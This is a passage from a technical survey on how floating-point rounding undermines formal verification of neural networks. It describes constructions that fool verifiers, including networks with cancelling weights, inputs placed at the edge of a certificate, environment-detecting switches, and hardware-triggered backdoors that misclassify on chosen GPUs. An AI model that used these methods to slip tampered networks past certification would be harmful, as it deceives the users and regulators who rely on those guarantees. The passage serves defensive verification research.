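The proposed defence changes every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. This has little effect on ordinary networks. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, and the share of vulnerable images stayed at 4.38%. But the backdoor's two large weights no longer cancel exactly. Their difference is now in the millions, so the added 1 no longer matters. About half the time the difference is negative, C is always 0, and the backdoor stops working. Otherwise C is large enough for the solver to detect. On altered classifiers whose backdoor survived the change, MIPVerify with Gurobi detected it for 98.3% of the test images.

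Zombori and colleagues propose this defence only against their own construction. They also considered giving the solver higher precision than the network uses. That might work against this network, but someone could then design another that rounds in a way the solver does not reproduce.

They ran quick tests on four other verifiers and describe the results as preliminary. ReluVal, which uses interval arithmetic, gave the right answer on the simple network but could not read the image classifier. Neurify called the altered classifier safe on all 1,000 images they tried, though a bug in Neurify may be the reason. Nnenum called it safe on 180 of 980 images and RefinePoly on 33 of 980. Ordinary attack programs, which run the network and search for inputs that change its answer, did better than the verifiers. One succeeded on more than 30% of images and another on more than 90%, although both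 failed on a more complicated trigger pattern.

All of these mistakes were about the exact model. If a proof checker had redone the calculation in rational arithmetic, it would have computed C = 1 and rejected the claim.

### Inputs at the edge of a certificate

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained two small convolutional networks, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. Without changing the trained weights, they searched for images that MIPVerify wrongly certified as robust.

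A certified image usually passes by a wide margin, so the attack first dims it until MIPVerify only just certifies it. Within the permitted distance of the dimmed image, the attack then searches for the point where the winning class has its smallest lead over the others. If that lead is below about a millionth, rounding can reverse it. Moving one pixel by less than a millionth makes the float32 scores change irregularly, even when no neuron switches on or off and the exact scores would change in proportion. Finally, the attack changes pixels at random by about 2 × 10⁻⁷ until the network gives a different class.

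They repeated this for 32 images from each dataset and for five ways of computing the convolutional layers in PyTorch. The search refuted the certificate in 82 of the 320 cases.

| How PyTorch computed the convolutions | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, as a matrix product | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, as a matrix product | 1 | 7 |
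| Graphics card, standard convolution | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method saves multiplications but has larger rounding errors than the other methods, and it was the easiest to exploit. Every row used the same weights, so the number of false certificates depended partly on which library routine ran. In many of the failed cases, MIPVerify timed out before the search came close enough to the edge.

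These cases combine errors from both sources, since Gurobi calculates in float64 and the network in float32. Jia and Rinard prove why an exact solver would not have been enough. For an input x, let g(x) be the smallest lead of class t over the other classes among all inputs within the permitted distance of x. A complete verifier with exact arithmetic certifies x whenever g(x) is positive. If the exact network is continuous, so is g. Since g is positive at an input where the network robustly answers t and negative at an input where it answers something else, g takes every value in between, including arbitrarily small positive ones. An exact verifier therefore correctly certifies some inputs with a lead far smaller than the rounding error of a float32 run.

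Incomplete verifiers avoid many of these edge cases because their bounds are loose. CROWN, which propagates linear bounds through the layers, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard had to build a special network to get a false guarantee from CROWN. When CROWN can show that a layer's neurons are always switched on, it merges that layer with the next by multiplying their weight matrices, so its calculation differs from the one the network performs. In the network they built, one neuron should stay at 0 for all permitted inputs but comes as close as possible to switching on. The network compares this neuron's score with a constant score of 10⁻⁷, which is always higher by CROWN's calculation. For all five implementations, Jia and Rinard found inputs for which rounding lifted the neuron above 10⁻⁷.

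They warn against verifying at a distance of 0.1 and then claiming robustness only at 0.09999. Nothing shows that this safety margin is large enough, and the network's designer can scale its scores up or down at will. An exact solver's result would require running the network in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep learning library that does this.

### What later verifiers changed

MIPVerify was among the leading complete verifiers when these attacks appeared. Many leading verifiers now use branch and bound. They split the problem into smaller cases and bound the outputs in each case by propagating linear bounds, which graphics cards can do quickly. Szász and colleagues write that the solver weakness exploited in 2021 is absent from sound verifiers based on bound propagation.

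Some verifiers still use solvers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, won the competition. The winner uses branch and bound for most problems and mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, and it needs a Gurobi license for some benchmarks.

A verifier can protect its own calculations without exact arithmetic by rounding outward (rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up). Suppose it computes 2⁵⁴ + 1 − 2⁵⁴ this way in float64, from left to right. The first sum lies between 2⁵⁴ and 2⁵⁴ + 4, so the result lies between 0 and 4. This range is wide but contains the correct value, 1, so the verifier cannot conclude that the neuron is off, and at worst it answers "unknown".

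It is less clear how many current verifiers guard against their own rounding error. Szász and colleagues count CROWN and its early successors among the methods that bound the exact value correctly. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. He names PyRAT, third in the 2026 competition, as one that rounds outward. According to its developers, α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, but this doesn't show whether it rounds outward, since outward rounding also uses floating point.

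Verifiers also go wrong for reasons unrelated to rounding. For *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The paper also notes that in the 2023 competition Marabou reported every instance of one benchmark as verified, but this was unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver. Checking a verifier's proofs independently in exact arithmetic guards against ordinary bugs as well as rounding errors.

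Rounding in a neural network makes it hard to judge a verifier's results. In the VNN-COMP verification competition, a tool that claims a violation has to supply an input that causes it, and the organizers then run the network on that input. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes cases in which the same input gave different outputs on different hardware. The organizers responded by scoring the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

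In 2026 the competition's organizers dropped the tolerance on inputs, because enlarging the permitted region can make a true property false. They run each submitted input on the processor with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running trained networks. If the output violates the property, the counterexample counts, and any tool that claimed the property loses 150 points, while a correct answer earns 10. If the output doesn't violate the property but comes within 10⁻⁴ of doing so, the tool that found the input still earns full points, but the other tools lose nothing.

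Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results still depend on the software, even though using a fixed software setup makes them reproducible. Under these rules, a verifier that is correct about the exact model could in principle lose 150 points to a counterexample that exists only because of rounding in the reference run.

### Refuting a certifier that calculates exactly

Isolating the effect of the network's rounding requires a verifier that makes no rounding errors of its own. Tobler and colleagues' certifier is close to ideal for this because it computes with exact fractions. It is also conservative, because it overestimates how fast the network's scores can change. It was an open question whether this overestimate was large enough to offset the rounding errors in a float32 run.

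Murray tested this on the three networks from the original evaluation, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. He ran them in float32 with every operation rounded as IEEE 754 prescribes, so library shortcuts could not affect the results. Generative AI helped develop parts of the search, but the results do not depend on trusting it, because Murray rechecked every pair of inputs in exact rational arithmetic. He confirmed that the two inputs are close enough, that the certifier's test passes, and that the float32 network gives them different classes.

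Murray's first search looked for any counterexample. It started from a test image, found a nearby point that the network classified differently, and repeatedly halved the line between them until it reached the boundary between the two classes. Murray stopped after finding 30 counterexamples for each of the three networks. The distances ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The usual distances for certifying these networks are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, at least 70,000 times larger.

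The distances shrink as the number format becomes more precise. In float16, a 16-bit format whose unit roundoff is 8,192 times that of float32, the search found counterexamples at distances from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³. In float64, the distances were between 10⁻¹⁶ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. One would expect this pattern if rounding alone caused the counterexamples.

The second search took every test image certified at the usual distance and looked within that distance for another image that the float32 network classifies differently. Both images had to have 8-bit pixels, with values k/255. The search found no counterexamples for the three networks as trained, though it can miss ones that exist.

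A short calculation explains why. The certifier passes an image x if the winning class's float32 lead over each rival exceeds L × ε, the Lipschitz bound times the certified distance. Call the excess s, the slack. The exact lead at a nearby image x′ is lower by at most L × ε. Say it is lower by L × ε − c, where c measures how much the certifier overestimated. For x′ to refute the certificate, its float32 lead must be zero or negative, so the float32 lead must fall by at least L × ε + s. The two falls then differ by at least s + c, and rounding at x and x′ has to account for all of that difference:

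rounding error at x + rounding error at x′ ≥ s + c

Each error here is the size of the deviation in the lead. For most certified test images, s and c together are far larger than the rounding errors of a float32 network of this kind. Both can be almost zero when an image is close to a class boundary and the distance ε is tiny, and the first search found its counterexamples under these conditions.

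### How cancellation amplifies rounding

Murray's third experiment kept the certifier and the number format and changed only the weights. He added a large constant bias to every neuron in the last hidden layer and set the output layer's biases to cancel its effect. The constant was one million for MNIST and three to four million for the other two.

The MNIST network's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at distance 0.3. For 24 of the certified images, the search now found an 8-bit image within that distance that the float32 network classifies differently from the original. The other networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy and had many more false certificates.

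| Network | Certified distance | Refuted, as trained | Refuted, with cancelling biases | Share of certified images refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are lower bounds, again because the search can miss counterexamples.

Suppose a neuron's value is 0.3, which float32 stores with an error of about 10⁻⁸. Float32 numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to this value gives 1,000,000.3125. Subtracting 1,000,000 then gives 0.3125, an error of 0.0125, which is about a million times larger than the original error.

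In the altered networks, most of the rounding error arises in the output layer. This layer multiplies its weights by numbers in the millions and adds the products, and each partial sum has an error in proportion to its size. The final bias removes the large constant but not these errors. Murray estimates that this raised the deviation by about six orders of magnitude.

The altered network adds 1,000,000 to each neuron's value before a ReLU and subtracts it afterward. In exact arithmetic the two constants cancel, so (0.3 + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000 is 0.3. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, but it has no effect here as long as no neuron's value is below −1,000,000 before the addition. Under that condition, the altered network computes the same function over the real numbers as a network without the constants or that ReLU. A proof assistant would accept a proof of this equality. Any theorem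 about the outputs of one exact model, including a robustness theorem, then also holds for the other.

The two networks behave very differently in float32 because only one of them produces intermediate values in the millions. Any theorem about the exact model applies equally to both, and the certifier's bound L is the same for both because it does not depend on the biases.

A larger L would not fix this, because any such bound requires the change in the output to shrink to zero as two inputs approach each other, and rounded outputs can jump. The left-to-right output of the alarm neuron jumps from 0 to 2 between x₂ = 1 and the next float32 number, about 10⁻⁷ away. Murray therefore leaves L unchanged and subtracts a separate bound on the deviation. The resulting certifier rejects every false certificate from his experiments.

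### Is rounding too small to matter?

Rounding in one float32 operation changes the result by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, and networks tolerate much larger changes. When Zombori and colleagues randomly changed every weight of their MNIST classifier by up to 1%, its accuracy stayed at 98.11%. With changes of up to 10%, it fell to 97.88%. Many people who work with neural networks would therefore say that rounding errors are too small to worry about, which would make a proof about the exact model as good as a proof about the float32 network.

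However, accuracy is an average over test images, while a certificate covers every input within a given distance. The argument applies to certificates only if the rounding errors are small compared with the gaps between class scores, the certified property holds by a comfortable margin, and nobody has chosen the weights to amplify the errors.

For a moderately sized float32 network with ordinary weights, rounding errors are usually small compared with the leads. Murray's second search is good evidence of this, since it went through more than 20,000 certified test images across three networks and refuted none of the certificates. But all three networks were trained to keep the scores from changing quickly with the input, and they consist of dense layers without biases, so the search could not test for errors caused by biases that cancel.

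The size of the rounding error depends on both the precision and the software. In float16, the largest distances at which Murray found counterexamples were only about 16 to 33 times smaller than the usual certified distances. In Jia and Rinard's test, the Winograd method produced 32 false certificates in 64 attempts, and the standard GPU convolution produced 9. An estimate of rounding error made for one routine may therefore be too low for another.

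The risk that rounding error invalidates a certificate depends on the input and on who chooses it. Suppose the slack of certified images is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rounding can shift a lead by a millionth. About one certified image in a million would then have too little slack to be safe. That risk is small for images that arrive at random, but an attacker who can choose the inputs can search for these images, and Jia and Rinard's proof shows that a complete verifier will always certify some.

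Restricting inputs to 8-bit images makes the attacker's task harder. The counterexamples on unaltered networks depend on pixel differences thousands of times smaller than one 8-bit step, so saving the images in an ordinary format would normally destroy the counterexamples. The restriction did not protect the networks with cancelling biases, whose counterexamples were all 8-bit images. It also cannot be applied to data such as physical measurements, which have no fixed steps.

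Some tools search for the largest distance at which a network is provably robust, stopping where the proof only just succeeds. If the verifier is complete, the reported distance leaves almost no margin for rounding error. A user can restore some margin by claiming a smaller distance, but the right reduction depends on how far the float32 network deviates from its exact-arithmetic model, and the verifier has not calculated that deviation.

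The assumption about the weights is reasonable for people who trained the network themselves. Zombori and colleagues note that ordinary training involves randomness and usually penalizes large weights, which makes the trained network insensitive to small changes. A network that relied on two huge numbers cancelling would be sensitive to them, since a slight change to either number would break the cancellation.

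Numerical failures can still happen by accident. Jia and Rinard mention that the verifier MIPVerify has returned NaN on networks after unimportant weights were removed to save computation. The failure was in the verifier's arithmetic, not the network's, but it shows that routine processing can produce weights on which numerical software behaves badly.

The assumption fails when the weights come from someone with a reason to deceive. Jia and Rinard describe a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from outside, and Zombori and colleagues describe an official body that certifies AI systems for safety. In both cases the supplier benefits from a certificate, and a certificate about the exact model does not rule out the kind of change that Murray made. Measuring test accuracy would not have revealed the change either, since his altered MNIST network lost only 0.07 percentage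 points of accuracy.

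## Why the deployed float32 network is not a single function

In Jia and Rinard's experiment, the number of false certificates depended on which convolution routine PyTorch used, even with the same weights. Descriptions of a network rarely include such implementation choices, which vary between machines. One file of float32 weights can therefore produce different outputs for the same input, and sometimes different predicted classes.

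### What IEEE 754 leaves open

IEEE 754 specifies the result of each addition or multiplication, but it lets compilers and libraries choose how to order and group the thousands of these operations in a neuron's formula.

The most important choice is the order of the sum. Modern processors have SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") instructions, which add several pairs of numbers at once. A 256-bit register can hold eight float32 running totals, and a 512-bit register can hold sixteen. The processor combines the totals at the end, so machines with different register widths group the same terms differently. Using several cores, or the many threads of a graphics card, divides the sum further.

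A compiler may also merge a multiplication and the addition after it into a fused multiply-add. For a neuron with weight 4,097, bias −16,785,408 and input 4,097, the exact product is 16,785,409. Float32 cannot represent odd integers above 2²⁴, so it rounds the product to 16,785,408, and adding the bias gives 0. A fused multiply-add does not round the product before adding the bias, so it returns 1.

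Software may keep intermediate results in a wider or narrower format than float32. The three-weight neuron from the exact-model section gave −1/2 at the input (1, 1, 1) when its terms were added from left to right in float32. Adding them in the same order in float64 gives the exact answer, 1/2. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with float32's exponent range but only 8 significant bits, the result is −1/2. In float16, whose largest finite number is 65,504, the weight 16,777,216 becomes infinity, so the neuron subtracts infinity from infinity and returns NaN.

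Some runtimes replace subnormal results with zero, as Murray notes, usually because the hardware handles subnormals slowly. This departs from the IEEE 754 default rules, but it is common enough that he extended his error analysis to cover it. Suppose one layer multiplies the input 1/2 by the weight 2⁻¹²⁶ and the next layer multiplies the result by 2¹²⁷. The output is 1 under the default rules but 0 on a runtime that flushes subnormals, because the first product, 2⁻¹²⁷, is replaced with zero.

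The exponential and the hyperbolic tangent vary too, since correct rounding is optional for them. The behavior of C's mathematical library depends on the implementation (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*). The documentation of one implementation, MUSL, guarantees correct rounding for the float32 square root but only small errors for other functions. CORE-MATH, another library, is meant to round all its functions correctly. Updating the library can change the output of a network that uses tanh.

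### Fifteen ways to add four numbers

At the input (1, 1, 1), the three-weight neuron adds four numbers:

A = 16,777,216, B = 1, C = −16,777,216, D = −1/2

Swapping the two numbers in an addition never changes the result, so only the grouping matters. The four numbers here can be grouped in 15 ways. Every grouping gives 1/2 in exact arithmetic, but together they give four different results in float32.

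| Float32 result | Number of groupings | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 1 | ((A + B) + C) + D | no |
| 0 | 6 | (A + B) + (C + D) | no |
| 1/2 | 4 | ((A + C) + B) + D | yes |
| 1 | 4 | ((C + D) + A) + B | yes |

Two threads that each add two numbers would naturally use the grouping in the second row. It loses both small terms, because A + B rounds to 16,777,216 and C + D rounds to −16,777,216. The last row loses only the bias D, so its answer is too large. All these calculations use the same weights, the same format and correctly rounded additions, but eight output "yes" and seven output "no".

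Ten numbers have more than 34 million groupings, and a thousand have more than 10²⁸⁰⁰, which is too many to check one at a time.

### What a model file records

ONNX is an open file format for moving trained networks between programs. An ONNX file lists the network's operations, such as matrix multiplication, and their weights. It does not specify the order of the additions inside a matrix product, so that order depends on the program that runs the file. Manino and colleagues conclude that formats like ONNX lack the implementation details needed to verify the network as it runs. The organizers of the VNN-COMP competition had the same difficulty, so they now judge counterexamples with one fixed version of one runtime.

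A C program is more specific, since it fixes the order of the additions. Manino and colleagues tested whether existing software verifiers, which check ordinary programs for bugs, can handle neural networks written in C. Their benchmark has 912 problems, each with a known answer, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Eight leading tools gave the correct answer to 11% of the problems on average and a wrong answer to 3%. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying the source code of the library functions made no visible difference.

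One verification problem asks whether the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), ever decreases as x grows. In exact arithmetic it never does, but in float32 it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a number just above 15. A C-level verifier is meant to find such decreases, which a verifier for the exact model cannot detect.

### Measured differences between machines

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran the same trained image classifiers with TensorFlow 2.5.0 on 75 computers in two commercial clouds and their own laboratory. They compared the lists of class probabilities bit by bit and found up to 26 different lists for the same model and input.

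The 64 computers without a graphics card produced between 3 and 16 different lists, depending on the model, but each computer always gave the same list for a given model. The 11 graphics cards produced between 8 and 10 different lists, and no two cards that gave stable results agreed. In 39 of 99 cases, a graphics card gave different outputs when Schlögl and colleagues repeated the calculation on the same machine.

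On ordinary processors, the differences depended on the SIMD instructions used. Nine Intel and AMD processor designs fell into five groups within which outputs were identical when the work ran on two cores, and into three groups when it ran on 16. Splitting the work among more cores leaves each core with too little to fill its widest registers, so processors with different registers start to add in the same order.

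On graphics cards, outputs varied between runs because the software chose different convolution algorithms. Before the first run, it times each available algorithm once on random data and picks the fastest. Other load on the machine can change which one is fastest. On an Nvidia P100, the software chose six different sequences of algorithms in 33 runs, which led to four different outputs.

Across 14 processor configurations, one classifier gave nine different outputs in float32, four in float64 and three in float16, so the extra precision of float64 did not remove the variation. Schlögl and colleagues kept the original weights when they switched format. In float16, the machines fell into different groups with matching outputs, a change they describe as rather chaotic.

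These differences rarely changed the predicted class. In a talk on the work, Schlögl and colleagues showed a clothing image that the network labelled "shirt" with confidence 0.98742348 on an Intel processor and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. For an image close to the boundary between two classes, the network's label was "shirt" on the Intel processor but "coat" on the AMD processor. Test accuracy would almost never reveal such a case.

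The order in which a program adds numbers can vary between runs even when the algorithm is fixed. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) added the same numbers ten times using OpenMP, a common system for dividing a C program's work among processor threads. OpenMP lets threads combine their subtotals in any order, and the ten runs gave five different totals, which differed around the sixteenth digit. When the researchers forced the loop to add in order, all ten totals were identical.

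Shuffling a list of a million random float64 numbers before adding them changed the total by up to about 4 × 10⁻¹³. Float32's unit roundoff is about 537 million times larger than float64's, so the same experiment in float32 would show much larger changes. When sums of a million numbers were repeated thousands of times on graphics cards, the variation was normally distributed, as people often assume, for one way of programming the sum but not for another. An error estimate that assumes normally distributed noise therefore needs checking on the actual system.

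*Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) reports that the order of summation alone can change the class assigned to an unchanged input, mainly when the input is near a decision boundary. The experiments covered a linear classifier and graph neural networks, which work on data such as molecules or social networks and rely heavily on parallel sums. Standard tests overstated the robustness of these networks by up to 4.6%. An attacker without access to the network could cause a wrong classification by running other work on the same graphics card, which could change the order of the sums.

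### Language model servers

A language model may give two different replies to the same request. Many services deliberately choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. Rounding can also cause different replies, even when the server always picks the highest-scoring token. The model generates one token at a time and gives every possible next token a score. If the two highest scores nearly tie, a rounding difference can change which token is picked. Later tokens depend on that choice, so the rest of the reply can change too.

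*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) traces these differences to the order of floating-point operations, which changes with the software and hardware. The paper reports that one model, given the question "Did England lose a game in the 1966 World Cup?", produced different scores when run on different systems. Most such differences do not show in the reply, but they can help identify which system produced it.

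Many techniques that make servers fast change the order or precision of operations, or the way they are carried out, according to *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026). Servers also process requests from several users together in a batch. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues note in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) that batching can change the order of operations too, so a reply can depend on how many other people are using the service.

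*Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reported cases of language model software making errors without warning. About 19.4% came from floating-point behavior, such as errors building up in bfloat16, with no mistake in the program's logic. The study covers only problems that someone noticed and reported, so the figure does not measure how often replies differ in normal use.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

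Szász and colleagues allow for this variation by making the deployed network's output depend on the environment as well as the input. Write F(x, E) for the set of outputs that the network can produce for the input x in the environment E. If E fixes every choice, the set has one member. If the three-weight neuron runs in float32 and the threads may add in any order, then at (1, 1, 1)

F = {−1/2, 0, 1/2, 1}

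In a proof assistant, F can be a function that returns a set, or a relation between inputs and outputs. Robustness then means that every output for every nearby input gives the same class. The neuron fails this test even when the input does not change.

Szász and colleagues use F to distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact model's output, even though it computes them in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output in F(x, E). They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, even for verifiers that use interval arithmetic, the standard way to achieve theoretical soundness.

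The slides *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) use the float64 sum 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 to show how interval arithmetic can fail even when it rounds outward. Float64 numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart.

| Order | Float64 result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ | from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

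In the third order, both additions are exact, so the interval contains only the exact value, 2⁵³ + 2. The verifier's result is therefore correct by the theoretical definition, but a machine that adds in either of the other two orders returns 2⁵³, which lies outside the interval.

The intervals contain the machine's result if the verifier uses the machine's order and format. Rounding to nearest always gives a number between the rounded-down and rounded-up results, so if the machine's running total lies inside the verifier's interval before an addition, it also lies inside afterward, and so on to the end of the sum. If the order is not fixed, this argument fails at the first addition, because the two calculations no longer have the same running totals.

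A more precise verifier can produce bounds that exclude the deployed network's output. For the three-weight neuron, interval arithmetic in float32 from left to right gives bounds of −1/2 and 3/2, which are wide but contain all four float32 results. The same calculation in float64 involves no rounding, so it gives exactly 1/2, as exact arithmetic does, and excludes the float32 machine's answer of −1/2.

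This is why Szász and colleagues claim that exact verification does not solve the problem. The more precisely a verifier bounds the exact model's outputs, the less room those bounds leave for differences in the deployed network's outputs. An exact result is still useful if someone also proves how far the deployed network's outputs can be from the exact model's, but the verifier does not provide that proof.

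### Networks that respond to their environment

Szász and colleagues tested whether this matters for actual tools by building networks that detect the environment they run in. The simplest detector computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right, which gives 0 in float32 and 1 in float64. To detect the order of summation, a network can add the numbers in the table above and then subtract 2⁵³, which leaves 0 for one order and 2 for another. The rest of the network uses the detector's output as a switch, so that it classifies images normally in one environment and misclassifies them by design in another.

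Several well-known verification methods were tested on networks altered to detect the environment they run in, and each method was vulnerable to at least one of the attacks, even those that correctly bound the exact model. The verifier finds the network safe in one environment, but the network misbehaves in another. None of the tested tools is therefore practically sound. The tests don't show how often the tools are wrong about networks that nobody has tampered with, since a network from ordinary training has no such detector.

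The constants in these detectors are enormous, so someone inspecting the weights could look for them. Other work produces the same effect with ordinary weights. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can amplify the small differences between the libraries that do the matrix arithmetic, such as Intel's MKL, Nvidia's CUDA and Apple's Accelerate. In a later paper on hardware-triggered backdoors, they changed the network instead of the input.

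That paper starts by filling a 100 × 100 matrix with 0.01 and summing the squares of its entries, which should give 1. An Nvidia A100 gave 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 gave 0.99999905. Float32 stores 0.01 as a slightly smaller number, so the exact sum for the stored values is about 0.99999996, and the A100's result is the closest float32 number to it. Neither card malfunctioned, but the H100 grouped the additions differently and accumulated more rounding error.

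Möller and colleagues then altered trained image classifiers so that one chosen image got different classes on two graphics cards. They tested three classifiers on five Nvidia card setups. The attack worked in more than 94% of attempts, except for one pair of setups that always gave identical results on one classifier. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, and the attack worked in float32 as well as in 16-bit formats.

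They also tested defenses. Changing the batch size stopped some backdoors but not others. Running a float32 network partly in lower precision cut the success rate to between 10% and 25%. Training the network for one more step on clean data worked better, leaving about 6% of the backdoors working in one classifier and less than 1% in the others. But extra training changes the weights, so anyone with a theorem about the old weights has to prove it again for the new ones.

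A robustness certificate gives some protection against this second attack. The attack moves the boundary between two classes right next to the chosen image, so even the exact model is not robust there, and a sound verifier would not certify that image at the usual distances. A certificate does not give this protection against networks with environment detectors, because their exact model can be perfectly robust.

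### Fixing the order

The most direct reply to Szász and colleagues is to choose one order of operations, verify the network in that order, and make the deployed program use it. Mathematicians who rely on interval arithmetic already make a similar assumption. *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (2026), a computer-assisted proof in statistics, states that its calculations are valid only if the computer performs the operations in the written order, without regrouping them or merging a multiplication and an addition into one rounded step. The paper calls these the usual assumptions for such proofs. They are much easier to meet for a program written for one proof than for a network on a graphics card.

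Programmers can make a parallel sum repeatable. In the simplest parallel method, each thread adds its number to a shared total as soon as it is ready, so the order of additions depends on timing. Shanmugavelu and colleagues describe alternatives in which each block of threads repeatedly adds its numbers in pairs, waiting for all its threads to finish each round, until one subtotal is left. The last block to finish adds the subtotals in a fixed order, so the grouping is the same in every run.

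The paper also tests a Groq chip that is deterministic by design, and it favors this approach because it does not depend on each programmer being careful. Two of the paper's authors work for a company owned by Groq.

Repeatable results on one machine are not enough for a theorem that covers several machines. Schlögl and colleagues call a network's execution deterministic if the same machine always gives the same output, and consistent if all machines give the same output. TensorFlow has an option to use the first available convolution algorithm instead of timing them all to find the fastest. But different cards offer different algorithms, so two cards can still give different outputs. Schlögl and colleagues expect full consistency to make networks slower, and compare this with cryptography, where developers accepted slower code after researchers showed that running times could leak secret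 keys.

If the order is fixed, F(x, E) has one member for each input, and the deployed network is a function again. One can define this function in a proof assistant and state theorems about it, provided the definition includes every choice in the environment: the grouping, the format of each intermediate result, fused multiply-adds, subnormals and the code for functions such as tanh. These theorems do not cover a copy of the network run on a different graphics card.

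### Covering every order

The alternative is to prove a property for all the outputs in F(x, E). Szász and colleagues argue that this is much harder computationally than bounding the exact model. A sum of a thousand terms has too many orders to try them all, and checking only a simple order such as left to right can miss the worst case. For the three-weight neuron, adding left to right gives the smallest result, but the largest comes from an order that adds the two negative numbers first.

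By February 2026, the group had written a verifier for this problem. Szász's slides present two versions, FPSoundIBP, which uses the interval bound propagation described earlier, and FPSoundSymbolic. Both are built on an algorithm that handles sums whose order is unknown. According to the slides, these are the only verifiers that correctly bound the outputs of the group's own backdoored networks. The work is listed as in preparation for publication, and the slides include no running times and no figures for ordinary networks. Wide bounds would make the verifier safe but unhelpful, so its value depends on how many certificates it can still issue for ordinary networks.

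It takes less computation to bound the rounding error for all orders at once. The bound, as in *TAO* (2025), depends only on the number of terms and the sum of their absolute values, which don't change when a machine regroups the terms. Another option is to add integers, which avoids rounding in the sum and gives the same total in every order as long as nothing overflows.

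## Formal models of floating-point arithmetic in proof assistants

To prove a theorem about a float32 run, a user needs a definition of float32 arithmetic in the proof assistant's logic. Researchers write such definitions in two ways. A rounded-real model treats every value as a real number and rounds after each operation to a number that float32 can represent. A bit-level model represents every value by its 32 bits, or by an equivalent record of sign, significand and exponent, and defines each operation on that representation, including the cases with infinities, NaN and the two zeros.

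Rounded-real models suit proofs about rounding error, because the ordinary rules of algebra apply to everything except the rounding step. A proof assistant's kernel generally cannot evaluate these models, because they use real numbers. It can evaluate a bit-level model, which uses only integer calculations, but a proof in that model must handle every special case. Some libraries therefore define both models and prove that they agree as long as nothing overflows.

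### Formats and rounding in Flocq

Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond presented Flocq, a floating-point library for Rocq, in 2011, and several Lean libraries follow its design. Flocq defines a number format as a set of real numbers. For a nonzero real number x, let k be the integer for which 2^(k − 1) ≤ |x| < 2^k. Each format has a function f that sets the spacing between neighboring numbers of each size. The number x belongs to the format if it is a whole-number multiple of 2^(f(k)). Zero belongs to every format. TorchLean's *Flocq-style formats (FIX / FLX / FLT)* brings three of Flocq's choices of f to Lean.

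| Name | f(k) | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| FIX | a constant | fixed-point numbers, equally spaced everywhere |
| FLX | k − p | floating-point numbers with p digits and no limit on the exponent |
| FLT | the larger of k − p and m | floating-point numbers with p digits whose spacing never drops below 2^m |

Float32 is the FLT format with p = 24 and m = −149. For the number 1, k is 1 and f(1) is −23, so neighboring numbers just above 1 are 2⁻²³ apart. For a number near 2⁻¹⁴⁰, k − 24 would be about −163, but the spacing stops shrinking at 2⁻¹⁴⁹. Numbers this small are called subnormal.

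To round x, Flocq divides it by the spacing, rounds the quotient to a whole number and multiplies back:

round(x) = Z(x / 2^f(k)) × 2^f(k)

Z rounds a real number to a neighboring whole number, and each rounding mode has its own Z. In the default mode, Z rounds to the nearest whole number and breaks ties by choosing the even one. For 16,777,217, k is 25 and f(25) is 1. The quotient is 8,388,608.5, which Z rounds to 8,388,608, so the rounded value is 16,777,216, as in the running example.

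In this model, float32 addition is round(x + y), where x + y is the exact real sum. The model has no largest number, since FLT sets a minimum spacing between numbers but no maximum. For example, 2²⁰⁰ belongs to the format, although float32 overflows at 2¹²⁸.

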